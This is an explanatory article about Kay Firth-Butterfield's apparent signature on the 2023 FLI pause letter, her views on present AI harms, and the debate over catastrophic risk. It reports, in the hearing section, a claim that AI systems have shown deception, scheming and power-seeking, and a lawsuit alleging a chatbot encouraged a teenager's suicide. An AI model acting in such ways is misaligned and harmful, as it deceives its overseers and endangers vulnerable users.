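# Kay Firth-Butterfield, the 2023 AI pause letter and her views on AI risk

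## The March 2023 letter and why Firth-Butterfield supported it

Kay Firth-Butterfield is an English barrister and former judge who has worked on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2014. Until April 2023 she led the AI work of the World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly meeting of politicians and executives in Davos. During her last weeks there, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". FLI asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

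The best available evidence that Firth-Butterfield signed the pause letter is an unofficial copy of the list of signatories, which includes her name. She has not explained why she signed in any known interview, so her reasons can only be inferred from her work before the letter and her later comments on related subjects.

### From family law to the Forum

Firth-Butterfield practised as a family law barrister, according to Financial Remedies Journal's *Kay Firth-Butterfield* (2024), and later taught in the United States, focusing on human rights and human trafficking. She turned to AI after reading "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" in TIME in 2011. The article forecast human-level machine intelligence by 2030 and, by 2045, artificial intelligence totalling about a billion times all human intelligence. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in a 2025 profile that the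 article set her thinking about how people would live with machines that powerful, and what governance could do about it. Her interest in AI therefore began with forecasts about future machines, but much of her later work has been in responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI under rules on fairness, safety, transparency and accountability, which mostly concerns systems already on sale.

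In 2014 an AI startup in Austin, Texas, made Firth-Butterfield its chief AI ethics officer, the first known holder of such a title. *Conversations with Trailblazing Women* (Poughia, 2025) includes her own account of those years, in which she describes "thinking about the risks of AI to humanity, business, and governments". She added that she might now call the post Responsible AI Officer. Two years after her appointment, she co-founded the Responsible AI Institute, which provides organisations with tools for building safe and reliable systems.

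The strongest link between Firth-Butterfield's career and the pause letter is the 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) convened. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, from January 2026, lists her among the group that met there to create the Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI published. The second sentence of the pause letter comes from those principles and says that advanced AI could bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth, and that people should plan for it and manage it with matching care and resources. FLI said in its newsletter that more than 5,000 scientists who signed the principles shared its view. Anyone who had been at Asilomar would have recognised the letter's premise, but the principles contain no call for a pause.

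She joined the Forum in the second half of 2017 and stayed five and a half years, according to an early 2024 TIME profile. She wrote frameworks and playbooks for companies and governments, and advised the United Kingdom and Brazil. She also promoted particular uses of AI. In a January 2023 interview at Davos, two months before the pause letter, she spoke about a tool from the Turkish company Koç Holding that predicts within a 24-hour window where a wildfire will start, so that firefighters can clear the ground first. The interview, The Innovator's *Kay Firth-Butterfield, World Economic Forum*, mentions ChatGPT once, as something chief executives ought to be thinking about, and she expresses no alarm about it. Nothing in the pause letter would have stopped a project like the wildfire tool, so her signature doesn't necessarily mean she had changed her mind about the technology.

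### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. FLI called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During training, developers fit a model to enormous quantities of data, which for the largest models takes months and a great deal of computing power. Pausing it would leave existing products running and smaller models unaffected. FLI said it wanted only a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not a pause on AI development in general.

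Under the letter's terms, the pause had to be public and verifiable, and all the key actors had to take part. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. FLI did not name the governments or legal powers it had in mind, and it did not define how to measure "more powerful". A lab that wanted to comply would have had to judge whether a model would surpass GPT-4 before it could test the model.

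During the six-month pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems built under the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard taken from criminal trials. In a footnote, FLI cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as legal precedent. But the wording it quoted sets a much lower standard, requiring only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

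Developers were meanwhile to work with policymakers on governance, and here the list is long:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
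- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

FLI called this a minimum. Little of it depends on a pause, and a supporter of AI regulation could want every item without believing any lab should stop training. The newsletter links these measures to the pause with the sentence "Our societies need time to adapt."

FLI made its case for urgency through four questions near the top of the letter. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should we automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace us? And should we "risk loss of control of our civilization"? The questions progress from something chatbots could already do in 2023 to catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. FLI then wrote of all four, "Such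 decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

The letter drew more than 1,100 signatures in its first days, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had 27,565 by 5 May 2023, and its page now shows 31,810. The labs did not pause. When the six months ran out, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) quoted Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, as "pretty hopeful" about a coming British summit on AI safety, which he by then saw as the best chance of slowing development. Fortune (2026) reported a milder proposal in July 2026, when staff of several rival AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to back an international effort to build the tools that would let the world "pace" development, though they did not yet ask any company to slow down.

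### The evidence that she signed

The copy with her name on it is Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter*, a blog post from March 2023. Entry 1263 of 1,341 reads "Kay Firth-Butterfield", with no title or employer.

The name is unusual enough that the entry almost certainly refers to her, but it is less certain that she added it herself. The Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2023) admitted on 31 March that some names were added "incorrectly and maliciously" after people began sharing the pause letter on social media and before FLI was ready to publish it. FLI said it had since improved its process and vouched for the names at the top of the list, but hers was more than a thousand places down. The blog's copy of the list has slightly more names than ITPro counted, which also dates the copy to those first days, when the list was least reliable.

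The copy has its own errors. It lists Yves Moreau of the University of Leuven twice and gives Elias Sundqvist the description of Timothy Wirth, a retired US senator. Two lines above Firth-Butterfield, it lists a "Mark Rotenberg" without affiliation, although Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is already at number 22. Such errors would not add a name that was never on the list, but they mean that the blank after her name might be an accident.

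She probably did sign. She had attended FLI's 2017 meeting, and a prankster who chose her for being the Forum's head of AI would hardly have left off that title. But the source for her signature is one line on a careers blog. FLI did not include her in the sample of prominent signatories it printed in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), published that September, has statements from eight well-known signatories, but not from her. TIME, the IAPP, Poughia and The Innovator all published profiles of her or interviews with her between 2024 and 2026 that don't mention the pause letter. This is only weak evidence that she didn't sign, since the interviewers mostly wanted advice for businesses.

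Firth-Butterfield is not on record about whether she signed for the Forum or for herself. She still worked there when the list began to circulate, as TIME dates her departure to April 2023. The list does not name her employer, which is consistent with a personal signature, but many other signatories also gave no affiliation. No account of her career connects her departure with the pause letter. TU Wien's online biography, *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, gives her next post as executive director of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, which is part of the Forum's own network of technology centres.

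### The Forum's news round-up

At the end of March 2023, Firth-Butterfield summarized the month's AI news for the Forum's website in *AI leaders call for pause in systems training*, with the pause letter as the top story. By then the letter had more than 1,400 signatures. The article names Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk among the signatories, and notes that Musk co-founded OpenAI and that his foundation helps to fund FLI. It does not mention Firth-Butterfield signing the letter.

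Half of the item covers the other side. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted a tweet in apparent response, which the article explains through his blog post of 24 February, a month before the pause letter. In the post, Altman acknowledged the dangers of "misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption" and wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential, while continuing to build. FLI's letter quoted the same post's remark that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and replied, "That point is now", but the digest omits this exchange.

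We can learn little from the article about what she thought. It is a neutral news summary with no first-person comment on any of its stories, and some of its wording is imprecise. It refers to a pause in "development", where FLI wrote of training, and to GPT-4 as "ChatGPT 4". If she had signed the letter, a disclosure would have been appropriate. Its absence is weak evidence that she did not sign, or it may only mean that her byline on a monthly digest was a formality.

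The byline can also mislead readers about dates, because it describes her as a senior research fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, as though she had already left the Forum. The website has apparently attached her newer title to the older article, since the same title appears on the World Economic Forum's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, an author page that mentions a prize she won in 2024. The World Economic Forum's video explaining the letter, *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, features Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who complained that people mistook the letter for a ban on AI research.

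### What is known of her reasons

Firth-Butterfield does not say in any known interview what she wanted the six months for, whether she expected any lab to stop, or which of FLI's demands she endorsed. Her signature doesn't settle these questions, because FLI wrote in its notes of 31 March that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". People could sign the letter for different reasons, such as worry about propaganda or about extinction.

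The question of a pause came up early on the podcast Firth-Butterfield hosted with Miriam Vogel. After the January 2023 Davos meeting, they recorded an episode titled "Davos in Review: Should we hit 'pause' on generative AI?" EqualAI's show notes list generative AI's power and limitations and investors' role in responsible development as topics, but they don't include her answer to the question in the title. The later 2023 episodes are the most likely place to find one.

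Her remarks in the following years fit the pause letter in some respects. She told TIME in early 2024 that she is "not an AI pessimist", and she opposed keeping AI out of toys and classrooms altogether, preferring to find a responsible way for children to use it. That attitude is more consistent with a temporary halt and a list of rules than with a ban. She told the IAPP that people could act now to be on the right path for 2045 or 2050, and could have acted in 2011, "but we sort of don't do it and then we're all scrambling".

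In the same conversation she made a point similar to FLI's line about unelected tech leaders. She said companies such as OpenAI and Google were working towards superintelligent AI, though society had never said it wanted this, and she asked whether "commerce" should make that decision or "we the people and our elected governments". She thought the people should. This is the best available clue to what might have persuaded her in the pause letter. But she said it two years after the letter, and she was discussing whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, which is a broader question than whether to go six months without a successor to GPT-4.

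## What she says about present harms and catastrophic risk

Since leaving the Forum, Firth-Butterfield has talked mostly about AI systems that people already use. Her longest treatment of them is *Coexisting with AI* (2025), a book for general readers that came out in January 2026, although Wiley, its publisher, dates it to December 2025. The book follows Shakespeare's seven ages of man, from smart toys for small children to robots that care for the old, with chapters on lovers, soldiers and justice in between.

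On 14 January 2026, in the week of its release, she gave evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. The date comes from Parliament's web page for the inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, because the header of the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, has the wrong year. Her warnings about harm are part of a case for using AI. She told the committee that people across the richer countries have lost trust in AI, and that it would be "a huge shame" to lose its benefits as a result.

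### Biased data and unequal access

Firth-Butterfield told The Daily Texan, the student newspaper of the University of Texas at Austin, in 2024 that there is a "paucity of data from women and persons of color". A model learns patterns from examples, so it tends to make more mistakes about groups for which it has few. A system that learns from a company's past hiring will also copy the preferences of whoever did the hiring. In an interview for the technology site Dataconomy, she said that programmers bring their own values to the work and that only 22% of them are women, a figure that predates generative AI. She told TIME that biased software can deprive a worker of a job, unfairly reject a mortgage application or misjudge a security threat from someone's face.

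She also said that ChatGPT's users were "mainly white men based in America". At least the part about men is now out of date. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI inferred gender from first names and found that 37% of users had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% by July 2025. Her point about data still holds, because models learn mostly from text that was on the web before any chatbot existed.

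Internet access limits who benefits from AI. Firth-Butterfield told TIME that almost three billion people had no connection, and in 2026 she put the number at 2.6 billion, though the UN's telecommunications agency estimated that it had fallen to 2.2 billion by late 2025. People who are offline cannot use AI in their schools and clinics, and they write little of the text that models learn from. Companies then offer them systems built on American and European material, which she calls "digital colonisation".

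### False statements that people reuse

Firth-Butterfield is especially concerned that hallucinations, false statements that a generative AI system presents as fact, will be repeated once they are saved. She gave the committee the example of the NHS, Britain's public health service, where a staff member uses AI, a false output goes into NHS data and "lodges there", and the next AI system to use that data repeats it. She also told The Innovator about a global company that got bad press for publishing an AI-assisted report full of hallucinations. That report is now part of the company's own data.

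When her doctor asked to record a consultation, she agreed on condition that the doctor read any notes an AI system made from it, because an error could affect her treatment. At the hearing, Baroness Kennedy, a committee member, brought up a police chief in the Midlands whose decision had relied on a football match that never took place. Firth-Butterfield replied that everybody needs training to doubt chatbots' answers. The damage from such errors depends on how often staff check the output and how often anyone consults the stored errors, but she gave no figures for either.

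### How a false citation could become law

She thinks reuse is particularly dangerous in the courts. England and the United States have common law systems, in which a higher court's decision on a point of law binds lower courts in later cases. A false citation could become binding law like this:

1. A lawyer asks a chatbot for a case that supports a claim against a landlord. The chatbot invents one, with a plausible name, year and page number, and the lawyer cites it without checking.
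2. The opposing lawyer, short of time, answers the argument but does not look up the case.
3. The judge accepts the argument and cites the invented case in the judgment. The judgment itself is real, and legal databases publish it.
4. A year later, a careful lawyer finds the judgment, confirms that it exists and relies on it. If it came from a high enough court, the next judge has to follow it.

At that point, a rule that neither Parliament nor any earlier court made has become law. Lawyers normally catch invented cases by checking that the citation exists, but that check no longer works because the judgment they are citing is genuine.

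At least one false citation has reached the third step. A trial judge in the US state of Georgia signed an order in a divorce case that relied on two nonexistent cases, and the state's Court of Appeals threw it out in June 2025. The order would not have bound other courts, but the risk is greater when a higher court makes the mistake and nobody appeals.

Firth-Butterfield says the UK courts have warned about false precedent. She was probably referring to *Ayinde* (apparently the "Elandi" in the committee's uncorrected transcript), a June 2025 High Court ruling on two cases with invented citations. In one of them, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. She told The Innovator that lawyers who file hallucinations can go to prison, pay a fine or lose their licence, and that this applies equally to the head of their chambers or firm. She is broadly right about the lawyers who file them,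 though the court reserved the most serious penalties for deliberate deception. Her claim about heads of chambers and firms is too strong. The court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps against misuse and warned that it would ask whether they had done so, but it did not make them automatically liable for a colleague's false citation.

Even careful lawyers have to deal with false material from the other side. Colleagues in Firth-Butterfield's chambers told her they often find AI hallucinations in opponents' filings, and one found a deepfaked medical report in a personal injury case. Losing parties accept a ruling partly because they believe it rests on real law and evidence. She told The Innovator that if AI destroys that belief, the result will be "massive social upheaval". False filings are well documented, but she offered no evidence for her prediction of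 upheaval.

### Deepfakes, companions and agents

In early January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, flooded the social network X with sexualised images of women and minors. Firth-Butterfield thought this showed that people do not behave humanely "without help from laws and regulations". She also suggested, more tentatively, that AI had already weakened people's sense of dignity by treating them as data points, and that this might explain why so many joined in.

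AI companions are chatbots that play the part of a friend or lover. Firth-Butterfield is not surprised that lonely young people turn to them, but says they need to understand the dangers, including greater isolation. She mentioned a lawsuit alleging that a teenager's AI "lover" talked the teenager into suicide. In her evidence to Parliament, she referred to a bereaved parent's settlement with Google and Character.AI, the company behind the chatbot. Because they settled, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

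When The Innovator asked her about the biggest current issues, she began with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Many companies let each department create its own, and without proper limits agents can "create havoc really quickly". Her example for the committee was Air Canada, which doesn't fit well because the chatbot on the airline's website gave bad information but took no action. It wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

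The case better supports her view that AI should not have legal personhood. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. Firth-Butterfield told the committee that an AI system is not sentient, cannot appear in court and probably has no money to pay damages.

### Surveillance and weapons

In *Coexisting With AI*, an interview about the book, CEO Monthly asked her which risks in politics, conflict and national security concern her most. She named pervasive surveillance, "even in democratic states", and said the book discusses how Hitler could have used AI. She did not explain in the interview how AI increases this risk, but presumably it makes a police state cheaper to run, because software can now do much of the work that once required large numbers of informers and clerks.

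She also named as a concern the use in civil policing of military-grade autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. She pointed to their use in Ukraine. She asked that they meet a very high standard of reliability and that governments keep them out of domestic use, but she didn't call for a ban on them in war.

### Three of her figures

Firth-Butterfield told both The Innovator and CEO Monthly that each prompt uses about a quarter of a litre of water. Google measured its own Gemini assistant in 2025 and found that the median text prompt consumed 0.26 millilitres, so her figure is about 960 times Google's.

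Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, leaving out the water used to generate their electricity and the water used in training. Google put the electricity at 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, and US power generation consumes about 3.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour on average, so generation adds roughly 0.74 millilitres. That brings the total to about 1 millilitre per prompt, and her figure is still some 250 times too high.

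Older estimates are closer to hers. In *Making AI Less Thirsty* (2023), Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated that GPT-3, a 2020 model, used 10 to 50 millilitres of water per medium-length response, including the water used to generate electricity. In 2024 the Washington Post, working with Ren, estimated 519 millilitres for a 100-word email from GPT-4, about twice her figure. A long task for an agent can also use far more water than a short question. But a quarter of a litre is much too high as a figure for every prompt in 2026.

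Her claim that generative AI hallucinates "up to 60%" of the time has some basis, but only in particular tests. In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. Overall, more than 60% of the answers were wrong, with rates for individual tools from 37% to 94%. Matthew Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that general chatbots hallucinated in 58% to 88% of answers to questions about US federal cases. A related Stanford study of specialised legal research tools found rates of roughly 17% to 33%. The questions in these tests were hard, so the results don't measure the error rate in everyday use.

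She went further in Parliament, saying that hallucinations do not decrease however good the models get. This is wrong as a general rule. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, the hallucination rate fell from 62% for GPT-4o to 37% for GPT-4.5, which came out nine months later. But OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in a test about public figures, twice the rate of its predecessor o1.

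The third figure is that some 20% of American men have an AI intimate partner. She gave no source, but the closest match is a 2025 survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University. It found that 19% of US adults, women included, had ever chatted with an AI system that simulates a romantic partner. Among men aged 18 to 30, the share was 31%. The survey doesn't support her claim, because someone who has tried such a chatbot doesn't necessarily have an AI partner.

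### Superintelligence, loss of control and extinction

A 2011 TIME article about the singularity drew Firth-Butterfield to AI. The Daily Texan describes the singularity as a hypothetical future in which technological growth becomes uncontrollable. She took from the article a question about living alongside machines in such a future, which does not settle whether people could control them.

Her first job in AI also began with someone's fears about the technology. She recalled on HPE's podcast *Technology Now* that she happened to sit next to the chief executive of an AI company on a ten-hour flight. According to The Daily Texan, he was worried about what he was creating, and by the end of the flight he had offered her a job. She told Parliament that in 2014 "probably only Stephen Hawking and a few of us" were thinking about the human future with AI. Hawking, the physicist, told the BBC that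 year that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, a warning Firth-Butterfield did not repeat when she mentioned him.

Her clearest statement on superintelligence is what she told the IAPP, that the public and elected governments should decide whether companies build it. That is a view about who has the right to choose, and someone could hold it while thinking superintelligence is safe. In the Dataconomy interview, published in March 2025, she said generative AI "just predicts the next word" and is "not actually intelligent". That description fits poorly with the agents she was warning about ten months later, but it doesn't contradict her concern about superintelligence, which would be a different kind of system.

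Firth-Butterfield told CEO Monthly, "Humans should be in charge of the machine." This is the closest she comes to discussing loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI. She was objecting to organisations that choose to put AI in leadership jobs, although it cannot think, feel or act like a human. In her example, people hand over control voluntarily and could presumably take it back.

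At the parliamentary hearing she sat beside Iulian Serban of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, one of the pause letter's best-known signatories, founded to build safer AI. Serban told the committee that AI systems had shown deception, scheming and power-seeking, and could have "catastrophic consequences, including the loss of human life". He then listed four risks that guardrails must address:

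- people misusing AI, for example to make weapons;
- systems that lie or deceive;
- leaks and theft of private data;
- unhealthy emotional bonds between users and chatbots.

Firth-Butterfield said she agreed entirely that "at least those four things need good guardrails". This is the closest she is known to have come to endorsing a warning about catastrophic risk. But she was not endorsing Serban's forecast, and his list did not include extinction.

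She did not bring up extinction at the hearing, or in the interviews with The Innovator and CEO Monthly. The committee was asking about human rights and The Innovator about "current issues", so neither gave her much reason to. CEO Monthly asked a more open question about risks as AI becomes more powerful, and she still chose surveillance, weapons and AI in leadership jobs. Her answer suggests where her priorities lie, but it doesn't show that she thinks extinction is impossible, because nobody asked her about it. She had a better opportunity to discuss it later that month in Davos, where she was due to speak in a New York Times debate, "Will AI Succeed Where Humans Have Failed". There is no known record of what she said.

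### Her remedies

Most of Firth-Butterfield's remedies are for organisations that use AI, and the one she stresses most is staff training. Some companies leave employees to train themselves, which she thinks fails because "they don't know what they don't know". Someone should check everything that AI helped to prepare before it leaves the building. Companies should decide what each agent is for and how to constrain it. She also told the committee that they should:

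- write down what performance is and is not acceptable;
- have an independent board review systems before use;
- make a senior executive responsible for AI;
- avoid generative AI where an older kind would do the job.

She wants the public to learn about AI too. At a TIME event in Davos on 21 January 2026, she called for an "AI literacy campaign amongst everybody", TIME reported. Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth* adds that workers, parents and other everyday users should help shape it, and that it should underpin any future certification of AI tools.

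Her first legal proposal is that AI systems should always identify themselves, because people who don't know that AI was involved in a decision cannot challenge it. She also wants developers of the largest models to owe the public a duty of care, and courts to hold them liable for damage. Negligence cases are already under way, but a settlement like Character.AI's produces no ruling that later claimants can use. She also suggested that companies publish declarations about their use of AI, modelled on those under the UK's Modern Slavery Act. The Act is a weak model because a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps.

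The proposal closest to the pause letter is compulsory insurance, which she called "maybe the fastest way of slowing down" to allow time to think about human rights. Insurers would charge more for systems they considered dangerous, or refuse to cover them, which would give developers a financial reason to wait. Bengio raised the same idea at the TIME event a week later. Insurance suits harms that happen often enough for actuaries to price. It would work much less well for catastrophic risk, because there are no past losses to calculate from and no insurer could pay for the damage.

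Firth-Butterfield also asked for legislation, a regulator and an ombudsman, though she admitted she was "probably clutching at straws". The committee later concluded that the UK needed an AI Bill to protect human rights. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government let the deadline for a response pass without making any commitment.

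She wants a new Geneva Convention for autonomous weapons because, she told The Innovator, the current one does not cover them. The 1949 conventions do not mention such weapons, but the general laws of war, including the duty to spare civilians, apply whatever weapon an army uses. Staff training and negligence claims would do little to restrain an army at war, but a new treaty could settle which decisions a human must make and who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

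## Where she, the letter's critics and other signatories disagree

Some critics of the pause letter said FLI was worried about the wrong dangers, some said it asked for far too little, and others said nobody could carry out the pause it described. Firth-Butterfield is not on record answering any of them. She probably signed the letter, but much of what she has said since fits the views of the critics who wanted to talk about present harms.

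### The case against the letter

The first work FLI cited in the letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. One of its authors, Timnit Gebru, had left Google after a dispute over it. On 31 March 2023 she and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a statement rejecting the letter. They agreed with some of its demands, such as watermarks for synthetic material, and noted that they had made similar proposals. But they thought FLI's talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these demands. They argued that the harm comes from companies' choices, such as taking people's work as training data and exploiting the workers who prepare it, and that describing AI as a mind that might escape control draws attention away from those choices and the people who make them. They wanted laws forcing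 companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products.

This argument doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible, so it is harder to answer than the complaint that FLI was writing science fiction. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported the same day that four experts had raised concerns about the letter citing their work. One of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, said AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Firth-Butterfield also described a route from existing systems to catastrophe when she warned that false evidence in court could end in social upheaval.

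Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made the complaint about attention most directly, writing in *No need to wait for the future* (2023) that "dwelling on imagined future catastrophes diverts attention from real ethical dangers". One of their examples was recruitment software that favours men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computer experts are men. They thought the focus on the long term did a disservice to the people such systems were already hurting.

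Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI for more than twenty years, refused to sign for the opposite reason. He thought a six-month pause would be better than none, but wrote in TIME that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expects a machine much smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, to kill everyone. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it, and he saw no prospect of making such a machine safe within six months. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. If he is right about the danger, FLI asked for far too little, but his policy risks war between nuclear powers and is hard to defend if the danger is much less likely.

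Bill Gates and Sam Altman questioned the design of FLI's proposed pause. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters in April 2023 that he did not see how asking one group to pause would solve the problem, and that he was unsure whether every country would agree to stop. Altman said at an MIT event that month that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also complained that an early version had wrongly said OpenAI was training GPT-5. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quotes that version and OpenAI's denial. Both men had a financial or professional interest in OpenAI continuing its work. The practical objection was still fair, because FLI demanded a verifiable pause without suggesting how anyone could verify it.

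### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes two possible effects of warnings about extinction. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, each headline about extinction leaves less for bias or deepfakes. But alarm about extinction might also bring new people and money to the whole subject, and some of both would go to work on bias. Häggström, whose own sympathies are with research on catastrophic risk, says only evidence can settle which effect is larger.

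He reports two early attempts to find out. Grunewald (2023) found that several measures of attention and resources for work on present harms rose substantially after the wave of coverage that spring. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the measures might have risen even more without the talk of extinction. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who had first encountered concerns about catastrophic risk gave more support to tackling present harms.

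Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It consisted of three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which every group rated as more likely than catastrophe.

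One result in the second experiment supported the critics. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the drop. It found an increase of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A modest distraction effect is still possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

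The critics were mostly talking about institutions, though, and a survey of people who have just read five headlines is little evidence of how a parliament spends its time or a foundation its money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, also makes this distinction, counting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treating the effects on funding, expertise and regulators as an open question.

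The evidence from government action in 2023 is mixed. At the British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with dangerous misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one dealt with harm to society, such as bias and election interference. But President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit, covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as safety tests for the largest models.

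Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment, and that the resulting excitement draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper also questions whether more investment has to distract people from present harms, since companies have reason to care about those that damage their brands.

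Critics were still making the case in autumn 2026, when the science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. But some of the critics' own predictions have held up poorly. Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote in 2023 that AI was not on a path to machines that could surpass human intelligence. In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research.

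The two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter, have since argued in *AI's existential crisis* (2026) that AI companies, which now warn that their products could be an existential danger, owe the people who pay for AI more than a promise of growth. This argument doesn't depend on the forecast, so someone who takes the warnings seriously could agree with all of it.

The two sides also apply different standards when judging whether a catastrophe is likely enough to deserve attention. A 2023 editorial in Nature called for discussion of "actual risks" instead of doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, defends the basic risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Under that rule, the critics would have to show that catastrophe is extremely improbable, not just call it speculative.

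Firth-Butterfield has not said in any known interview that one concern crowds out the other. The four guardrails she endorsed in Parliament covered both kinds of danger, and she did not suggest that they compete. Her career weighs against the crowding-out argument, since she entered the field because of a forecast about superhuman machines and has worked mainly on present harms. But how she chooses to divide her time doesn't settle the argument, because the critics are worried about legislators' time.

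### What a signature shows

In spring 2023 two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the letter's earliest signatories why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people, and others filled in a form.

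Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but he valued the letter as the first public statement in which many tech leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to get regulators' attention. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction, and he argued that even a 1% chance of it would be enough reason not to build more powerful systems.

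Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About three quarters of the people they wrote to sent nothing, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. MIT is overrepresented. FLI had also personally approached hundreds of experts before publication, and those experts may have had different motives from the thousands who signed online later. The study is good evidence that someone could sign without fearing extinction or expecting a pause, but it can't show how many of the 30,000 signatories did.

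Firth-Butterfield almost certainly took no part. The students thank 27 contributors by name, and she is not among them, although others stayed anonymous. Her name is also so far down the early copy of the list that they probably didn't email her.

Many of the worries they recorded resemble hers, including convincing falsehoods, emotional attachment to chatbots and a loss of public trust. Some contributors spoke of AI colonialism, much as she speaks of digital colonisation. This resemblance doesn't show that she signed for the same reasons. The critics who refused to sign shared many of these worries too, so these worries don't explain why anyone would want a pause.

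Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told WIRED that he signed the letter even though he did not agree with everything in it and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He signed because GPT-4 had arrived before researchers or the public had had time to explore what ChatGPT was good for and how people might misuse it. He wanted "a little bit of experience" with such systems before companies raced to build the next one. His argument for a pause rests entirely on present systems, and it would fit Firth-Butterfield's current advice that companies test AI and train their staff before relying on it. She has been a research fellow at the same university, but there is no evidence that she shared his reasoning.

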